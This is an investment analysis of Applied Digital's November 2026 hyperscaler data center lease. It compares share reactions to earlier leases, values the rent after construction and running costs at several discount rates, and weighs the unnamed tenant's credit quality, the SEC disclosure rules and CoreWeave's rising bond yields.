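Applied Digital's earlier announcements show how investors reacted to similar news on calmer days. The table leaves out CoreWeave's third lease, in August 2025, and the Polaris Forge 3 lease, in May 2026. The reported moves are not all comparable, because some are premarket moves and others are from later in the day.

| Announced | Lease | Share move | When | Nasdaq Composite that day |
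|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | CoreWeave's first two leases | about +48% | At the close | +0.7% |
| 22 October 2025 | Polaris Forge 2 | +4% to over +8% | Before the open | −0.9% |
| 23 April 2026 | Delta Forge 1 | over +12% | After the news, session unclear | — |
| 8 June 2026 | Delta Forge 2 | nearly +9% | After the close | Closed |
| 23 November 2026 | New lease | about +20% | At the close | +6.5% |

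The CoreWeave announcement in June 2025 is the clearest case. The Nasdaq barely moved, so almost all of the 48% rise was abnormal for any plausible beta. Those leases gave Applied Digital its first large AI tenant and changed what kind of company it was, so no later lease could have the same effect.

The October 2025 lease added about 45% to contracted revenue, but the early share price gain was much smaller. Reuters reporter Kachwala put the premarket gain at 4%, while Invezz's *Applied Digital stock surges after $5B AI contract* put it at more than 8%. Both figures are from the same morning, so the difference shows how much the reported gain can depend on when someone checks the price. The shares had already risen about 325% that year, and investors may have expected more leases.

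An abnormal return measures only the part of the news that surprised investors. If investors thought in early November that Applied Digital would soon sign another hyperscaler, the share price already included some of the lease's value. A small abnormal return would not necessarily mean, in that case, that the lease was worth little.

In April 2026, the shares rose more than 12% after the Delta Forge 1 announcement, according to Quartz, which cited Reuters. The lease brought in a second investment-grade hyperscaler and again increased contracted revenue by nearly half. It is unclear whether the gain lasted until the close, or how much of it came from the wider market.

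The Delta Forge 2 lease of June 2026 is the closest match for November's in contracted revenue. Asianet Newsable reported that the shares closed up 3.3% on 8 June and gained nearly 9% in after-hours trading as the company announced the lease. The 3.3% rise came before the announcement, so it wasn't part of the reaction. The after-hours gain is easier to interpret than most of the other figures because regular trading had ended for the day, although after-hours trading is thin too.

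Parameter linked an 8.8% rise on 15 June, a week after the announcement, to both the lease and a wider recovery in technology shares. The rise took the shares to about $46.38, only about 3% above the roughly $45 at which they had traded on the evening of 8 June. It makes little sense to add the two rises together or to treat the second as a fresh reaction to the lease.

Applied Digital was worth about $12 billion in June, so the after-hours gain came to roughly $1 billion. In November, the market model leaves about $130 million of the gain to be explained by the lease, which had slightly more contracted revenue than June's. If investors had added $1 billion again, the lease alone would have lifted the shares by nearly 30%, because the company was worth much less by then. The shares rose 20%, helped by one of the strongest rallies in years.

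Part of this gap may come from an exaggerated after-hours jump in June. But investors also seem to have become less willing to pay for a signed lease before the building exists. By November, they were much more concerned than in the spring about whether a company could finance and deliver its contracts.

### From $46 to $11.49

Between 15 June and 20 November, Applied Digital's shares fell 75%, from about $46.38 to $11.49. More than three-quarters of that fall had happened by 19 October, well before Huang resigned, when the shares closed at $19.30. The sell-off between 12 and 20 November accounts for only about a sixth of it.

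Applied Digital did not report losing any lease in that time. According to Sirois (2026), in *I'm Treating Applied Digital Like a Long-Term Call Option*, its October results showed almost exactly the same leased capacity and contracted revenue as in June. Prior still put the total at $36.2 billion in mid-November. The new lease then raised it by the full $5.4 billion, so the company could not have lost a large lease in between.

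New shares don't explain much of the fall either. Sirois noted that the number of shares had grown from 201 million to 292 million, which reduces each share's portion of the company's value. But the company's total value also fell by more than 70%, from between $12.2 billion and $13 billion in mid-June to about $3.5 billion, because investors had lowered their estimate of the business itself.

The leases could have been worth less in November than in June even though the total was unchanged, because contracted revenue doesn't fall when a tenant looks less likely to pay or a building becomes more expensive to finance. CoreWeave's high bond yields raised doubts about whether it would pay its share of the rent, nearly a third of the total, and Applied Digital still had to fund much of its construction. At the close on 24 November, the day after the new lease, contracted revenue was about 15%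 higher than in June and the shares were 74% lower.

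## What the contracted revenue is worth to shareholders

The base term of the November lease probably adds between $0.1 billion and $0.5 billion of value before financing, and renewals could add a similar amount. Contracted revenue is much larger because it counts a dollar due in 2045 the same as a dollar due in 2028 and leaves out the building's cost of roughly $1.8 billion. The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly return investors require for waiting and taking risk. At rates above about 11% or 12%, the base-term rent is worth less than it costs to earn.

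### Rent per megawatt

The average rent of $300 million a year, or $2.0 million per MW, is 21% higher than the $1.65 million per MW at Delta Forge 2. Delta Forge 2 is a good comparison because Applied Digital (2026) expects it to open in the first quarter of 2028, close to the date planned for the new capacity. Scott similarly put the new rent about 20% above that of the company's earlier hyperscaler deals.

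But the price may have risen by less than the 21% gap suggests. Long leases often raise the rent every year, so a longer lease has a higher average rent even if it starts at the same rate. If both rents grew 3% a year, the average would be 30% above the first year's rent over 18 years and 24% above it over 15 years. The longer term alone would then account for about 5 points of the gap. The first-year rents would be about $1.54 million and $1.33 million per MW, a difference of 15%.

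Applied Digital has not disclosed the rent increases, but its published totals allow an estimate. For the November lease, a first-year rent of $231 million rising 3.0% a year produces both totals, $5.4 billion over the first 18 years and another $7.3 billion over the next 15. The same method works for two of the spring leases, including the one at Polaris Forge 3, where Applied Digital put the total at $7.5 billion for the base term and $18.2 billion with every renewal.

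| Lease | Average rent per MW | Yearly increase that fits the totals | First-year rent per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 3 (May) | $1.67 million | 2.4% | $1.40 million |
| Delta Forge 2 (June) | $1.65 million | 2.5% | $1.38 million |
| New lease (November) | $2.00 million | 3.0% | $1.54 million |

On these figures, the new tenant's first-year rent is only 11% higher than at Delta Forge 2. Faster rent increases and the longer term account for the rest of the gap. This would be wrong if the renewal years follow a different formula, such as a single jump in rent when the base term ends. Still, 11% to 15% is probably a better estimate of the price rise than 21%.

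Investors could have expected some increase in the rental rate. In its July earnings call, Applied Digital (2026) told analysts that rates had risen over the previous six months. Chief executive Wes Cummins said the company was in advanced talks with two existing customers about another 100 MW and 150 MW, at materially higher rates and possibly for longer terms. The November lease matches the 150 MW deal in size, price and length, although the company has not said that they are the same.

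At the spring's typical rent of $1.67 million per MW a year, a 15-year lease of 150 MW would have come to $3.75 billion. The higher average rent adds $0.75 billion to that, and the three extra years add $0.9 billion, more than half of the increase to $5.4 billion.

The new rent is also about 9% above CoreWeave's average of $1.83 million per MW a year. Landlords usually charge riskier tenants more, so it is a good sign for Applied Digital that an investment-grade company has agreed to pay more than CoreWeave did in 2025. The new lease's longer term could explain about half of this gap too.

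### Discounting the rent

The present value of a single payment is:

present value = payment ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the payment. At 10%, a dollar due in one year is worth 91 cents today, and a dollar due in 18 years is worth 18 cents. Adding up 18 equal yearly payments gives a shorter formula for the whole base term:

value when rent begins = $300 million × (1 − (1 + r)^−18) ÷ r

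Discounted at 10% a year, the rent is worth about $2.5 billion today, or 8.2 times one year's payment. At 8% it is worth $2.8 billion, and at 12% it is worth $2.2 billion.

These values are as of the day the rent begins, which investors in November 2026 still had to wait for. If the full rent starts 18 months after the announcement, in late May 2028, the value at a 10% discount rate falls to $2.1 billion, or about 40% of the $5.4 billion, before subtracting any costs.

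Level payments are a generous assumption. If the rent instead starts at $231 million and grows 3% a year, the total is the same but more of it arrives later, so its value today at a 10% discount rate is just under $2.0 billion.

There is a good argument for a low discount rate because the tenant's promise resembles a bond. The tenant has an investment-grade rating and has committed to 18 years of payments. With 10-year US government bonds yielding 4.9%, a rate of 8% already adds about three points for risk. But there is also a good argument for a high rate, since the tenant owes nothing until it has a building, and Applied Digital might not finish it.

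Applied Digital could also lose contracted revenue by running its sites poorly. Cummins said on the July call that in almost every contract he has come across, customers can cancel if the landlord doesn't run the site well. The company described its earlier leases as non-cancellable, and a tenant still owes the rent if it changes its mind, but it may be able to leave after repeated outages.

Another way to choose a discount rate is to average what the building's financing would cost. If lenders provide 80% of the money at 7% and equity investors provide the rest for a return of about 15%, the weighted average is 8.6%. A range of 8.6% to 10% seems reasonable for this lease, and 12% is a cautious rate.

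### Power and upkeep

Applied Digital's first AI building gives the best evidence on running costs. In the quarter to 31 May 2026, the building earned $44.1 million of base rent from about 100 MW. Subtracting the property's operating expenses, property taxes and insurance left net operating income (NOI) of $39.9 million, or 91% of the rent.

The $4.2 million difference is too small to include the tenant's electricity. Running 100 MW of computers for the whole quarter takes about 221 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $11 million at 5 cents each. Unless the computers were idle most of the time, the tenant must be paying for most of the power, either directly or through reimbursements. The company collected $6.5 million in reimbursements that quarter, against $6.4 million of costs it could pass on.

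The investment newsletter LongYield (2026), in *Applied Digital*, compares this arrangement to a triple-net lease, under which the tenant pays most of a building's running costs. It puts the margin of a well-run owner of US industrial property between the high 60s and mid-70s percent. Applied Digital's margin is much higher, but it comes from one building with one tenant.

Needham analyst John Todaro asked in July whether a margin in the mid-80s would be a fairer assumption for the other buildings. Chief financial officer Saidal Mohmand answered that the company sets cautious targets and is working towards the higher figure at every campus. The new lease would bring in an average of $273 million of NOI a year at a 91% margin, or $255 million at 85%, before head-office costs, interest and income tax.

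### Construction cost and yield on cost

Applied Digital's buildings cost about $11 million to $13 million per MW. The analyst Derrick Whitfield gave this range on the July call, and Cummins accepted it. Cummins explained that the first one or two buildings on a campus are near the top of the range because their cost includes the land, the substation and the power lines, and that later buildings are cheaper.

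A 150 MW building would therefore cost between $1.65 billion and $1.95 billion, with a midpoint of $1.8 billion. The lower end is more likely if the November lease is the 150 MW deal from July, since Cummins described it as a third building on an existing Delta Forge campus. He also said one of the company's southern sites needs extra groundwork because of its soil.

The cost may turn out to be higher. In October 2025, Applied Digital estimated that the 300 MW at Polaris Forge 2 would cost $3 billion, or $10 million per MW, which is below the entire July 2026 range. Its spending is also hard to predict. Mohmand forecast capital expenditure of around $600 million for the quarter to August, but the company spent about $2.07 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital beats Q1 2027 expectations with 432% revenue surge* (2026). However, the company may have bought equipment early rather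 than paid more for it, and Cummins said in July that every project was on budget.

Tenants pay separately for fitting out data center interiors. In the quarter to May, Applied Digital billed $152.4 million for this work and, by LongYield's calculation, made a margin of about 4.5% on it. Fit-out produced 59% of the company's revenue that quarter, but at that margin it adds very little to a lease's value.

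Yield on cost is a building's yearly rent after operating costs (its net operating income, or NOI) divided by what it cost to build. For the new lease, average yearly NOI of $273 million on a cost of $1.8 billion is a yield of 15%. But Scott quoted Cummins telling CNBC on 18 November that the company's yields were "in the low double digits."

The two figures are consistent if Cummins meant the first year of each lease. With first-year rent of $231 million and a 91% margin, the new lease yields 11.7%. The same calculation gives about 10.5% for Delta Forge 2 and 10.7% for Polaris Forge 3. If 12% were instead the yield in an average year, when NOI is $273 million, the building would have to cost about $2.3 billion, or $15.2 million per MW. That is well above the company's range, and at that cost the base term would lose value at a 10% discount rate.

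In July, Mike Grondahl of Northland Securities told Cummins that investors kept asking why the three spring leases yielded less than competitors' deals. Cummins replied that the talks had taken a long time, that prices had risen since and that the company's cost estimates were conservative. He had also wanted investment-grade tenants first, to give the company a solid foundation. By the first-year measure, the November lease yields a little over one percentage point more than Delta Forge 2.

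A 12% yield on cost is a lower return than 12% interest on a bond, because a bondholder also gets the original money back, while a landlord has to recover the cost of the building out of the rent. A building that yields a level 12% for 18 years and is then worth nothing returns only about 9.8% a year. Cummins described the business as borrowing at around 7% and keeping the difference, but that difference overstates the profit unless the building is still worth a lot in 2046.

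### The value after costs

The table combines these figures, in billions of dollars. It assumes a 91% margin and a construction cost of $1.8 billion, spent evenly over the 18 months before the rent begins. In the last column, rent grows 3% a year instead of staying level, but the total rent is the same.

| Discount rate | Rent, when it begins | Rent, today | Rent after operating costs, today | Construction cost, today | Net value | Net value with growing rent |
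|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.81 | 2.51 | 2.28 | 1.70 | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 2.13 | 1.94 | 1.68 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| 12% | 2.17 | 1.83 | 1.67 | 1.65 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| 14% | 1.94 | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.63 | −0.18 | −0.32 |

The net value turns negative at a discount rate of about 12% with level rent and about 11% with growing rent. A higher rate lowers the net value because the company pays for the building within 18 months but collects the rent over the following 18 years. Raising the rate from 8% to 14% cuts the present value of the rent by more than a third, but that of the construction cost by only 4%.

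Small changes in the assumptions matter a lot, because the net value is the difference between two much larger numbers. At 10% and with level rent:

- An extra $1 million per MW of construction cost takes away about $140 million.
- A margin of 85% instead of 91% takes away about $130 million.
- A six-month delay in the rent, with the building already paid for, takes away about $90 million.

Any two of these together would remove most of the $260 million. At 8.6%, the net value is between $0.34 billion and $0.48 billion, which leaves more room for error. Shareholders must also share that value with any other equity investors in the project.

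Cummins has suggested a far more generous method. He said in July that data center businesses tend to sell for 20 to 25 times their NOI. At those multiples, the new building would be worth $5.5 billion to $6.8 billion once running, at least three times its cost.

That valuation depends on rent that no tenant has agreed to pay. NOI over the whole base term totals only $4.9 billion before discounting, so a buyer who paid 20 times the average year's NOI would lose money if the building earned nothing after 2046. Using the first year's NOI of $210 million gives a lower price, $4.2 billion to $5.2 billion, but the buyer would still rely mostly on growth and renewals for a profit.

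Investors were not valuing Applied Digital this way in November. Cummins put the NOI already under contract in July at more than $2 billion a year. Twenty times that is $40 billion. Building all 1,410 MW at $12 million per MW would cost about $17 billion. The remaining $23 billion, part of which would belong to outside investors, is more than six times the company's market value on 20 November. Either the shares were greatly undervalued, or investors doubted the multiple, the income or the company's ability to pay for the buildings.

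### The renewal options

The $12.7 billion total depends on the tenant renewing the lease, which is entirely the tenant's decision. Applied Digital warned in its June announcement that if customers don't renew, "we will not recognize further revenue from such customer" under the lease.

Whether the tenant renews will probably depend on what similar space costs at the time. If the rent keeps growing 3% a year, it will be about $2.6 million per MW in the first renewal year. If the market rent is then $3.5 million, the tenant would renew and save $0.9 million per MW. If the market rent is $1.5 million, the tenant could leave, or threaten to leave and negotiate a lower price. Applied Digital gets roughly the lower of the agreed rent and the market rent, so $12.7 billion is closer to a maximum than to a forecast.

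This is a little too pessimistic, because moving a data center is expensive and a site with a large power connection may be hard to replace, so a tenant might pay somewhat more than the market rate to stay. But the tenant will have to replace its computers several times during the lease, and it could move at one of those times. If the renewal rent follows the market, the option is worth less to the tenant, but the $7.3 billion is then only a guess about prices in the 2040s and 2050s.

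Even if the tenant were certain to stay for all 33 years, the $7.3 billion in renewal rent would be worth only about $0.58 billion today at a 10% discount rate, or $0.53 billion after operating costs.

The value of renewal is small compared with $12.7 billion but large compared with the net value of the base term, because the original construction cost is already covered. If renewal were certain, the lease's net value at a 10% discount rate would triple, from $0.26 billion to $0.79 billion. At 12%, renewal would add about $0.33 billion, making a lease that barely breaks even clearly profitable.

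A 50% chance of full renewal would add about $0.26 billion at 10%. The true figure could be lower because a building from 2028 will eventually need new cooling and electrical equipment, although Cummins expects the buildings to last more than 30 years. It could also be higher because a departing tenant would leave behind land, a substation and a grid connection that Applied Digital could offer to someone else.

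### Comparison with the rise in market value

Multiplying the share price gains by about 303 million shares gives the gains in total market value. The market value and share price that International Business Times reported on 23 November imply that share count, and Equibles' short-selling figures from mid-November imply almost the same number.

Earlier sources imply lower share counts. The company's quarterly loss of $111.6 million, or $0.39 a share, implies an average of about 286 million shares in the spring. LongYield's estimate that outside investors' $1.96 billion claim was worth $6.80 a share implies 288 million. StockStory's *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Reports Upbeat Q2 CY2026* (2026) gives a market value of $7.77 billion on 27 July, or about 295 million shares at that day's closing price. The count has been growing, so 303 million in November is plausible.

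| Measure | Gain per share | Gain in market value |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 23 November, about 10:13 a.m. | $2.95 | $0.89 billion |
| Monday 23 November, close | about $2.31 | about $0.70 billion |
| Tuesday 24 November, close | $0.73 | $0.22 billion |
| Monday's close after subtracting the market's effect (beta of 2.5) | about $0.43 | about $0.13 billion |

The base term alone does not justify a gain as large as Monday morning's. For 18 years of level rent to have a net value of $0.89 billion, the discount rate must be about 6.4%, which is lower than the 7% interest on the company's own June notes. An investor certain that the tenant would use every renewal could reach the same value at a rate between 9% and 10%, but that certainty would be hard to defend.

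Tuesday's gain and the market-model estimate are much closer to the net values at discount rates of 10% to 12%. This is weak evidence that investors made the same calculation, because Applied Digital's ordinary daily swings are too large to infer the value of one lease so precisely from the share price. At the company's 20 November market value, even a 10% move was worth about $350 million, more than the entire net value of the base term at a 10% discount rate.

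The right share price reaction can also differ from the lease's value. Investors may have expected this deal since the July call, so part of its value could already have been in the price. But they may also use the signed lease to revise their estimates of future ones. In July, Applied Digital was marketing another 1.7 GW. Suppose the new lease convinced investors that the company could charge $0.1 million more per MW each year than they had expected. On 1,000 MW of future leases, the extra rent over 18 years would be worth about $0.7 billion at a 10% discount rate, or somewhat less if the buildings opened after 2028. This is the strongest argument for a gain well above the lease's own value. It is weaker because Cummins had announced the higher prices four months earlier, though investors may reasonably have waited for a signed lease before believing them.

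### Whether investors overvalue backlog

Contracted revenue is a form of order backlog, the value of orders that a company has received but not yet fulfilled. In *Does the Stock Market Fully Appreciate the Implications of Leading Indicators for Future Earnings?* (2003), the accounting researchers Shivaram Rajgopal, Terry Shevlin and Mohan Venkatachalam studied how investors treat backlog. They estimated how well US companies' backlogs predicted the following year's earnings, then used later share returns to infer how much weight investors gave backlog. If investors expect too much from a large backlog, the company's shares should do badly when it reports those earnings.

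The researchers found that backlog helped predict earnings, but that investors gave it too much weight. Buying shares in the tenth of companies with the smallest backlogs, and betting against the tenth with the largest, earned abnormal returns. Professional analysts didn't make the same mistake in their earnings forecasts, so investors were probably not just copying overoptimistic analysts.

The finding may apply only loosely to Applied Digital. The study covered earnings one year ahead, whereas the November lease brings in no rent until 2028 and then runs for 18 years. A manufacturer with a large backlog often already has a factory, while Applied Digital has to raise money for a new building before it can earn anything from the lease. Both differences give investors more chances to overestimate or underestimate what a contract is worth.

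Applied Digital's market value fell from about 35 cents per dollar of contracted revenue in mid-June to less than 10 cents on 20 November. The after-hours gain in market value on the Delta Forge 2 lease was about 19 cents per dollar of new rent. The gain on the November lease was about 16 cents on Monday morning and 4 cents by Tuesday's close. By comparison, the base term's net value, discounted at 10%, is 2 to 5 cents per dollar.

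Investors may therefore have overvalued contracted revenue in June and corrected this by November. But the same fall would have followed if they had valued it sensibly in June and then raised their estimates of the buildings' financing costs. A discount rate a few percentage points higher is enough to eliminate the entire net value of a lease like this one.

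## What investors can tell about an unnamed tenant

Applied Digital described its new tenant as a tier-one, investment-grade hyperscaler. If that is accurate, the tenant is unlikely to default during the 18-year lease. But investors don't know the tenant's exact credit rating, which legal entity signed, whether a parent company guarantees the rent, or when the tenant is allowed to leave. They also can't tell whether it is an existing customer. If it is the company that signed the three spring leases, one tenant now accounts for more than 60% of contracted revenue.

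### How safe an investment-grade tenant is

Only "investment grade" has a fixed meaning in the tenant's description. "Tier-one" has no official definition, and Applied Digital has used "hyperscaler" loosely. Applied Digital (2025) counted CoreWeave as one of "two of the largest global hyperscalers" when it announced the Polaris Forge 2 lease. By July 2026, it was listing CoreWeave separately from its two hyperscaler customers.

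Investment grade covers ten ratings, from AAA down to BBB-. The large US technology companies that the industry usually calls hyperscalers are spread widely across that range. At the end of 2025, S&P rated Microsoft AAA, Alphabet AA+, Amazon AA, Meta AA- and Oracle BBB.

Rating agencies publish how often companies with each rating have defaulted. The figures below are rounded Moody's averages for 1970 to 2015, as reprinted in John Hull's textbook *Options, Futures, and Other Derivatives*. Moody's Aa and Baa correspond to S&P's AA and BBB.

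| Rating at the start | Defaulted within 15 years | Defaulted within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aa | 1% | 2% |
| A | 4% | 6% |
| Baa | 7% | 11% |
| Ba (below investment grade) | 24% | 30% |
| B (below investment grade) | 43% | 48% |

Over 20 years, a company rated Baa by Moody's has been about five times as likely to default as one rated Aa. S&P's tables show lower default rates than Moody's for the weaker ratings, partly because the two agencies treat companies whose ratings are withdrawn differently. About 4% of S&P's BBB companies default within 15 years. Both agencies' figures include companies whose ratings fell before they defaulted, which matters for a lease that runs into the 2040s.

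The November lease would be worth about $70 million less with a Baa tenant than with an Aa tenant, assuming a 10% discount rate, level rent, and no further rent after a default. The 20-year figures imply a default risk of about 0.1% a year for Aa and 0.6% for Baa. The extra risk would reduce the lease's value by as much as adding nearly half a percentage point to the discount rate. On the same assumptions, the base term's net value is $260 million, and an extra $1 million per MW of construction cost would reduce it by twice as much as the weaker rating would. The loss would be smaller if Applied Digital found another tenant after a default.

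Investors can learn a fair amount from the words "investment grade" even without the exact rating, as long as the rated company itself owes the rent.

### Who signs and who guarantees

Large companies often sign leases through subsidiaries, which may own little besides their contracts. The parent generally doesn't owe a subsidiary's debts unless it has guaranteed them. A landlord could accurately say that its customer is an investment-grade company even if its lease is with an unrated subsidiary. Applied Digital has not disclosed which entity signed the November lease or whether the lease is guaranteed.

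The CoreWeave leases show how much these details can matter. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that on 30 March 2026 CoreWeave transferred its lease on a 150 MW building to a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, and Applied Digital released the parent from that lease. The subsidiary also took over two of the four data halls in a 100 MW building that day.

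Applied Digital presented this as an improvement in credit quality, although it had released the parent, CoreWeave, from a lease. The subsidiary's refinanced debt was rated A3, well inside investment grade, while the parent was rated BB. In exchange for the release, CoreWeave gave "springing" guaranties, which take effect only after certain events, such as a missed payment, the bankruptcy of either company, or the end of the subsidiary's contract with its own customer.

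That last trigger suggests that the subsidiary's ability to pay depends heavily on whoever rents computing power from it, a company that the guaranty doesn't name. The guaranty is also least useful if CoreWeave itself goes bankrupt, because Applied Digital's claim would then join those of CoreWeave's other creditors.

CoreWeave also agreed to provide a $50 million letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the tenant doesn't, to secure the parent's remaining lease in the 100 MW building. At CoreWeave's average rent, and if the four data halls are the same size, $50 million covers between six and seven months of rent on that lease.

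Investors also can't tell what termination rights the tenant has. Even a AAA tenant may be able to leave if the landlord doesn't perform. Cummins has mentioned poor running of a site as one ground for cancelling. Simply Wall St's *Applied Digital Faces CoreWeave Dependence And Contract Risks For Future Revenue* (2026) also warns that late projects could trigger termination clauses, but it is an investor website's commentary rather than a reading of the contracts. A clause tied to delays would matter for the November lease because Applied Digital hasn't built the capacity yet.

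### Whether the tenant is an existing customer

Applied Digital was more forthcoming about its tenants in the spring. In April, it introduced the Delta Forge 1 tenant as "new" and as its second US-based investment-grade hyperscaler. In May, it said the same company had leased Polaris Forge 3, and in June, it announced a third lease with that tenant.

The November description seems vaguer. The company described the customer only as a tier-one investment-grade hyperscaler, according to *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease for 150 MW* (Faisal, 2026). Neither *AI-fastighetsbolag skriver hyresavtal värt över 50 miljarder* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish report based on the press release, nor International Business Times mentions a US-based tenant or a repeat customer. The release probably leaves out both details, though the news summaries may have dropped them.

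| Announced | Tenant's credit and location | Repeat customer | Stated investment-grade share of contracted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | US-based, investment grade | No | — |
| April 2026 | US-based, high investment grade | No | More than 50% |
| May 2026 | US-based, high investment grade | Yes, second lease | About 65% |
| June 2026 | US-based, high investment grade | Yes, third lease | About 70% |
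| November 2026 | Tier-one, investment grade | Not mentioned in news reports | About 75% |

The missing word "high" could mean that the new tenant has a lower rating than the Delta Forge tenant. It could also mean that the new tenant is the Polaris Forge 2 tenant, which Applied Digital described as investment grade without "high." But this evidence is weak, because Applied Digital also called the Delta Forge tenant simply "investment-grade" in one place in the June release.

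Applied Digital did not describe the tenant as a repeat customer in November. This is slight evidence that the tenant is new, because the company had cited customers' renewed trust in the spring as a sign of its reliability and had good reason to mention another repeat customer. But the November lease closely matches the 150 MW deal that Cummins was discussing with an existing customer in July, for a third building on a Delta Forge campus. If it is the same deal, the tenant is an existing customer, most likely the one already at Delta Forge.

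Neither Applied Digital nor the news reports of the November lease name the tenant. Applied Digital's technical record doesn't narrow the list, since Cummins said in July that every major hyperscaler had approved the company's designs. Guessing from which companies are spending the most on data centers would point to several candidates equally.

### What US rules require

A US-listed company must report a material agreement to the SEC on Form 8-K within four business days if it made the agreement outside the ordinary course of business. The form requires the date, the parties and the main terms, so the filing for such a lease would normally include the tenant's name.

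For a company that leases data centers, however, signing a tenant can count as ordinary business. The company can then announce the lease in a press release and choose what to include. But it has to file any contract on which its business is "substantially dependent," even if the contract is ordinary.

Applied Digital reported its first two CoreWeave leases on Form 8-K in June 2025 and attached the contracts. Those leases changed its business from hosting bitcoin miners to leasing data centers for AI, so it would have been hard to argue that the business didn't depend on them. That argument is easier to make about the November lease, which adds only about 15% to contracted revenue. If Applied Digital treats it as a material contract, the lease should appear with the quarterly report due in January 2027.

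Investors still wouldn't see everything, because a company may black out parts of a contract that are not material and that it treats as private. Since 2019 it has not needed the SEC's permission in advance. In the CoreWeave guaranty, Applied Digital blacked out how far the subsidiary's debt rating must fall before the parent is obligated to pay.

Under US accounting standards, a company must disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, and how much, but it doesn't have to name the customer. The SEC used to require the name if losing the customer would do serious harm. In 2020 it replaced that rule with a more general requirement to describe dependence on certain customers.

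The 10% rule applies to revenue the company has already earned, so it won't cover the new lease before rent begins in 2028. Even then, the lease might only just qualify, because its average rent of $300 million a year would be about 11% of the company's AI rent once every leased building is open. It would be a smaller share of total revenue, which also includes crypto mining and fitting out buildings.

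But by around 2029, the rule could let investors work out whether different leases have the same tenant, even if no tenant is named, because companies under common control count as one customer. If the new tenant is also the Delta Forge tenant, one unnamed customer would provide about $1.6 billion of average yearly rent. If it isn't, the largest customer would provide about $1.3 billion, and a smaller one might be listed separately.

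### Why companies keep tenants secret

Hyperscalers have their own reasons for secrecy. A competitor that knows where a company is adding capacity can guess at its plans, and landowners and utilities may ask for more money if they know who is buying. In 2019, the *Washington Post* reported that Google had negotiated tax breaks for a data center site in Midlothian, Texas, through a company called Sharka LLC. Applied Digital may simply have agreed to a confidentiality clause at the tenant's request.

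Landlords can also benefit from keeping a tenant unnamed. Anyone can divide the November lease's published rent by its megawatts to get $2.0 million per MW, but other customers don't know which company agreed to pay that. If they knew it was a competitor with the same bargaining power as theirs, they would have a better idea of how low a rent Applied Digital would accept. Competing landlords would also know whom to approach if the tenant were named.

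Research supports this commercial explanation. In *Proprietary Costs and the Disclosure of Information About Customers* (2012), Jesse Ellis, Edward Fee and Shawn Thomas studied what US companies chose to disclose about their large customers. Disclosure gives investors more information but can also help competitors, and they found that this risk was an important factor in companies' decisions to withhold information.

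The study makes Applied Digital's silence about the tenant's name look less suspicious, but it can't show that the tenant is as strong as the company suggests. It covered customers that were already buying, not tenants of buildings that don't exist yet. A company with a weak customer also has a reason to hide the name.

Other landlords also leave their tenants unnamed. On 1 December 2026, Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with "a developer of frontier AI models." That headline identifies the tenant's business but not its credit quality. Applied Digital's description mostly indicates credit quality instead, which makes it more useful for judging whether the tenant will pay its rent.

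### CoreWeave, the tenant investors can check

CoreWeave accounts for about $11.0 billion of the $41.6 billion in contracted revenue, or 26%. Its share of the rent Applied Digital collects has been much larger. At the end of July, all 175 MW of Applied Digital's operating AI capacity was at Polaris Forge 1, where CoreWeave is the only tenant.

Investors can see what lenders think of CoreWeave because the company is named and its bonds trade publicly, and lenders became far more worried during the autumn. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), citing Reuters, bonds that yielded 9.675% when CoreWeave issued them in June yielded about 15% by mid-October. The average yield on bonds below investment grade was 8.41% at the time (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*, 2026). Phillips and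 Peck (2026) wrote in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that investors saw CoreWeave as something of an early warning sign for AI stocks.

The yields kept rising in November. Owen (2026) reports in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* that a CoreWeave bond due in 2032 yielded more than 16% early in the month, and that insuring the company's debt against default cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's. Scott put the yield on the 2031 bonds at close to 18% on 25 November.

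That last figure is plausible but unconfirmed. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026) puts the yield on a 2031 bond at just over 16% at its mid-October peak, and CoreWeave's bonds were yielding more than 17% a month later. But the bonds' price jumped on 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, which lowered their yield. A yield near 18% two days later would mean most of that improvement had already disappeared.

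A yield of 18% is about 13 percentage points more than the US government was paying. If bondholders expect to recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, roughly the historical average for ordinary corporate bonds, that premium would compensate them for a default risk of about 20% a year. The real risk is probably lower, because investors in risky bonds also want to be paid for the uncertainty. It still looks far higher than is typical for CoreWeave's BB rating, since only about a quarter of companies with the equivalent Moody's rating have defaulted within 15 years.

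CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June, and Scott reported that CoreWeave expected between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion of interest expense in the fourth quarter. Once all 400 MW is open, its rent to Applied Digital will average about $183 million a quarter. That is small next to its interest expense, so whether CoreWeave can pay the rent depends mostly on whether lenders keep refinancing its debt.

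### If a tenant fails

Take-or-pay terms protect the landlord only if the tenant can pay, and US bankruptcy law limits how much of the promised rent a landlord can claim from a bankrupt tenant.

A bankrupt tenant can keep a lease or reject it. To keep the lease, it has to make up the missed rent and show that it can pay future rent. CoreWeave would have a strong reason to keep its leases wherever it still had paying customers, because its chips earn nothing without power and cooling. Moving the chips would be slow, and lenders with a claim on them would want them running. A CoreWeave bankruptcy might therefore interrupt Applied Digital's rent without ending it.

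If a bankrupt tenant rejects the lease, the landlord gets the building back and can claim damages. The US Bankruptcy Code caps the claim for future rent at the greater of one year's rent or 15% of the rent for the remaining term, and the 15% can't exceed three years' rent. If CoreWeave rejected all its leases with 14 years left and about $10.3 billion still to pay, Applied Digital could claim about $1.5 billion, assuming a court treated the contracts as ordinary property leases. At 40 cents on the dollar, it would receive about $0.6 billion.

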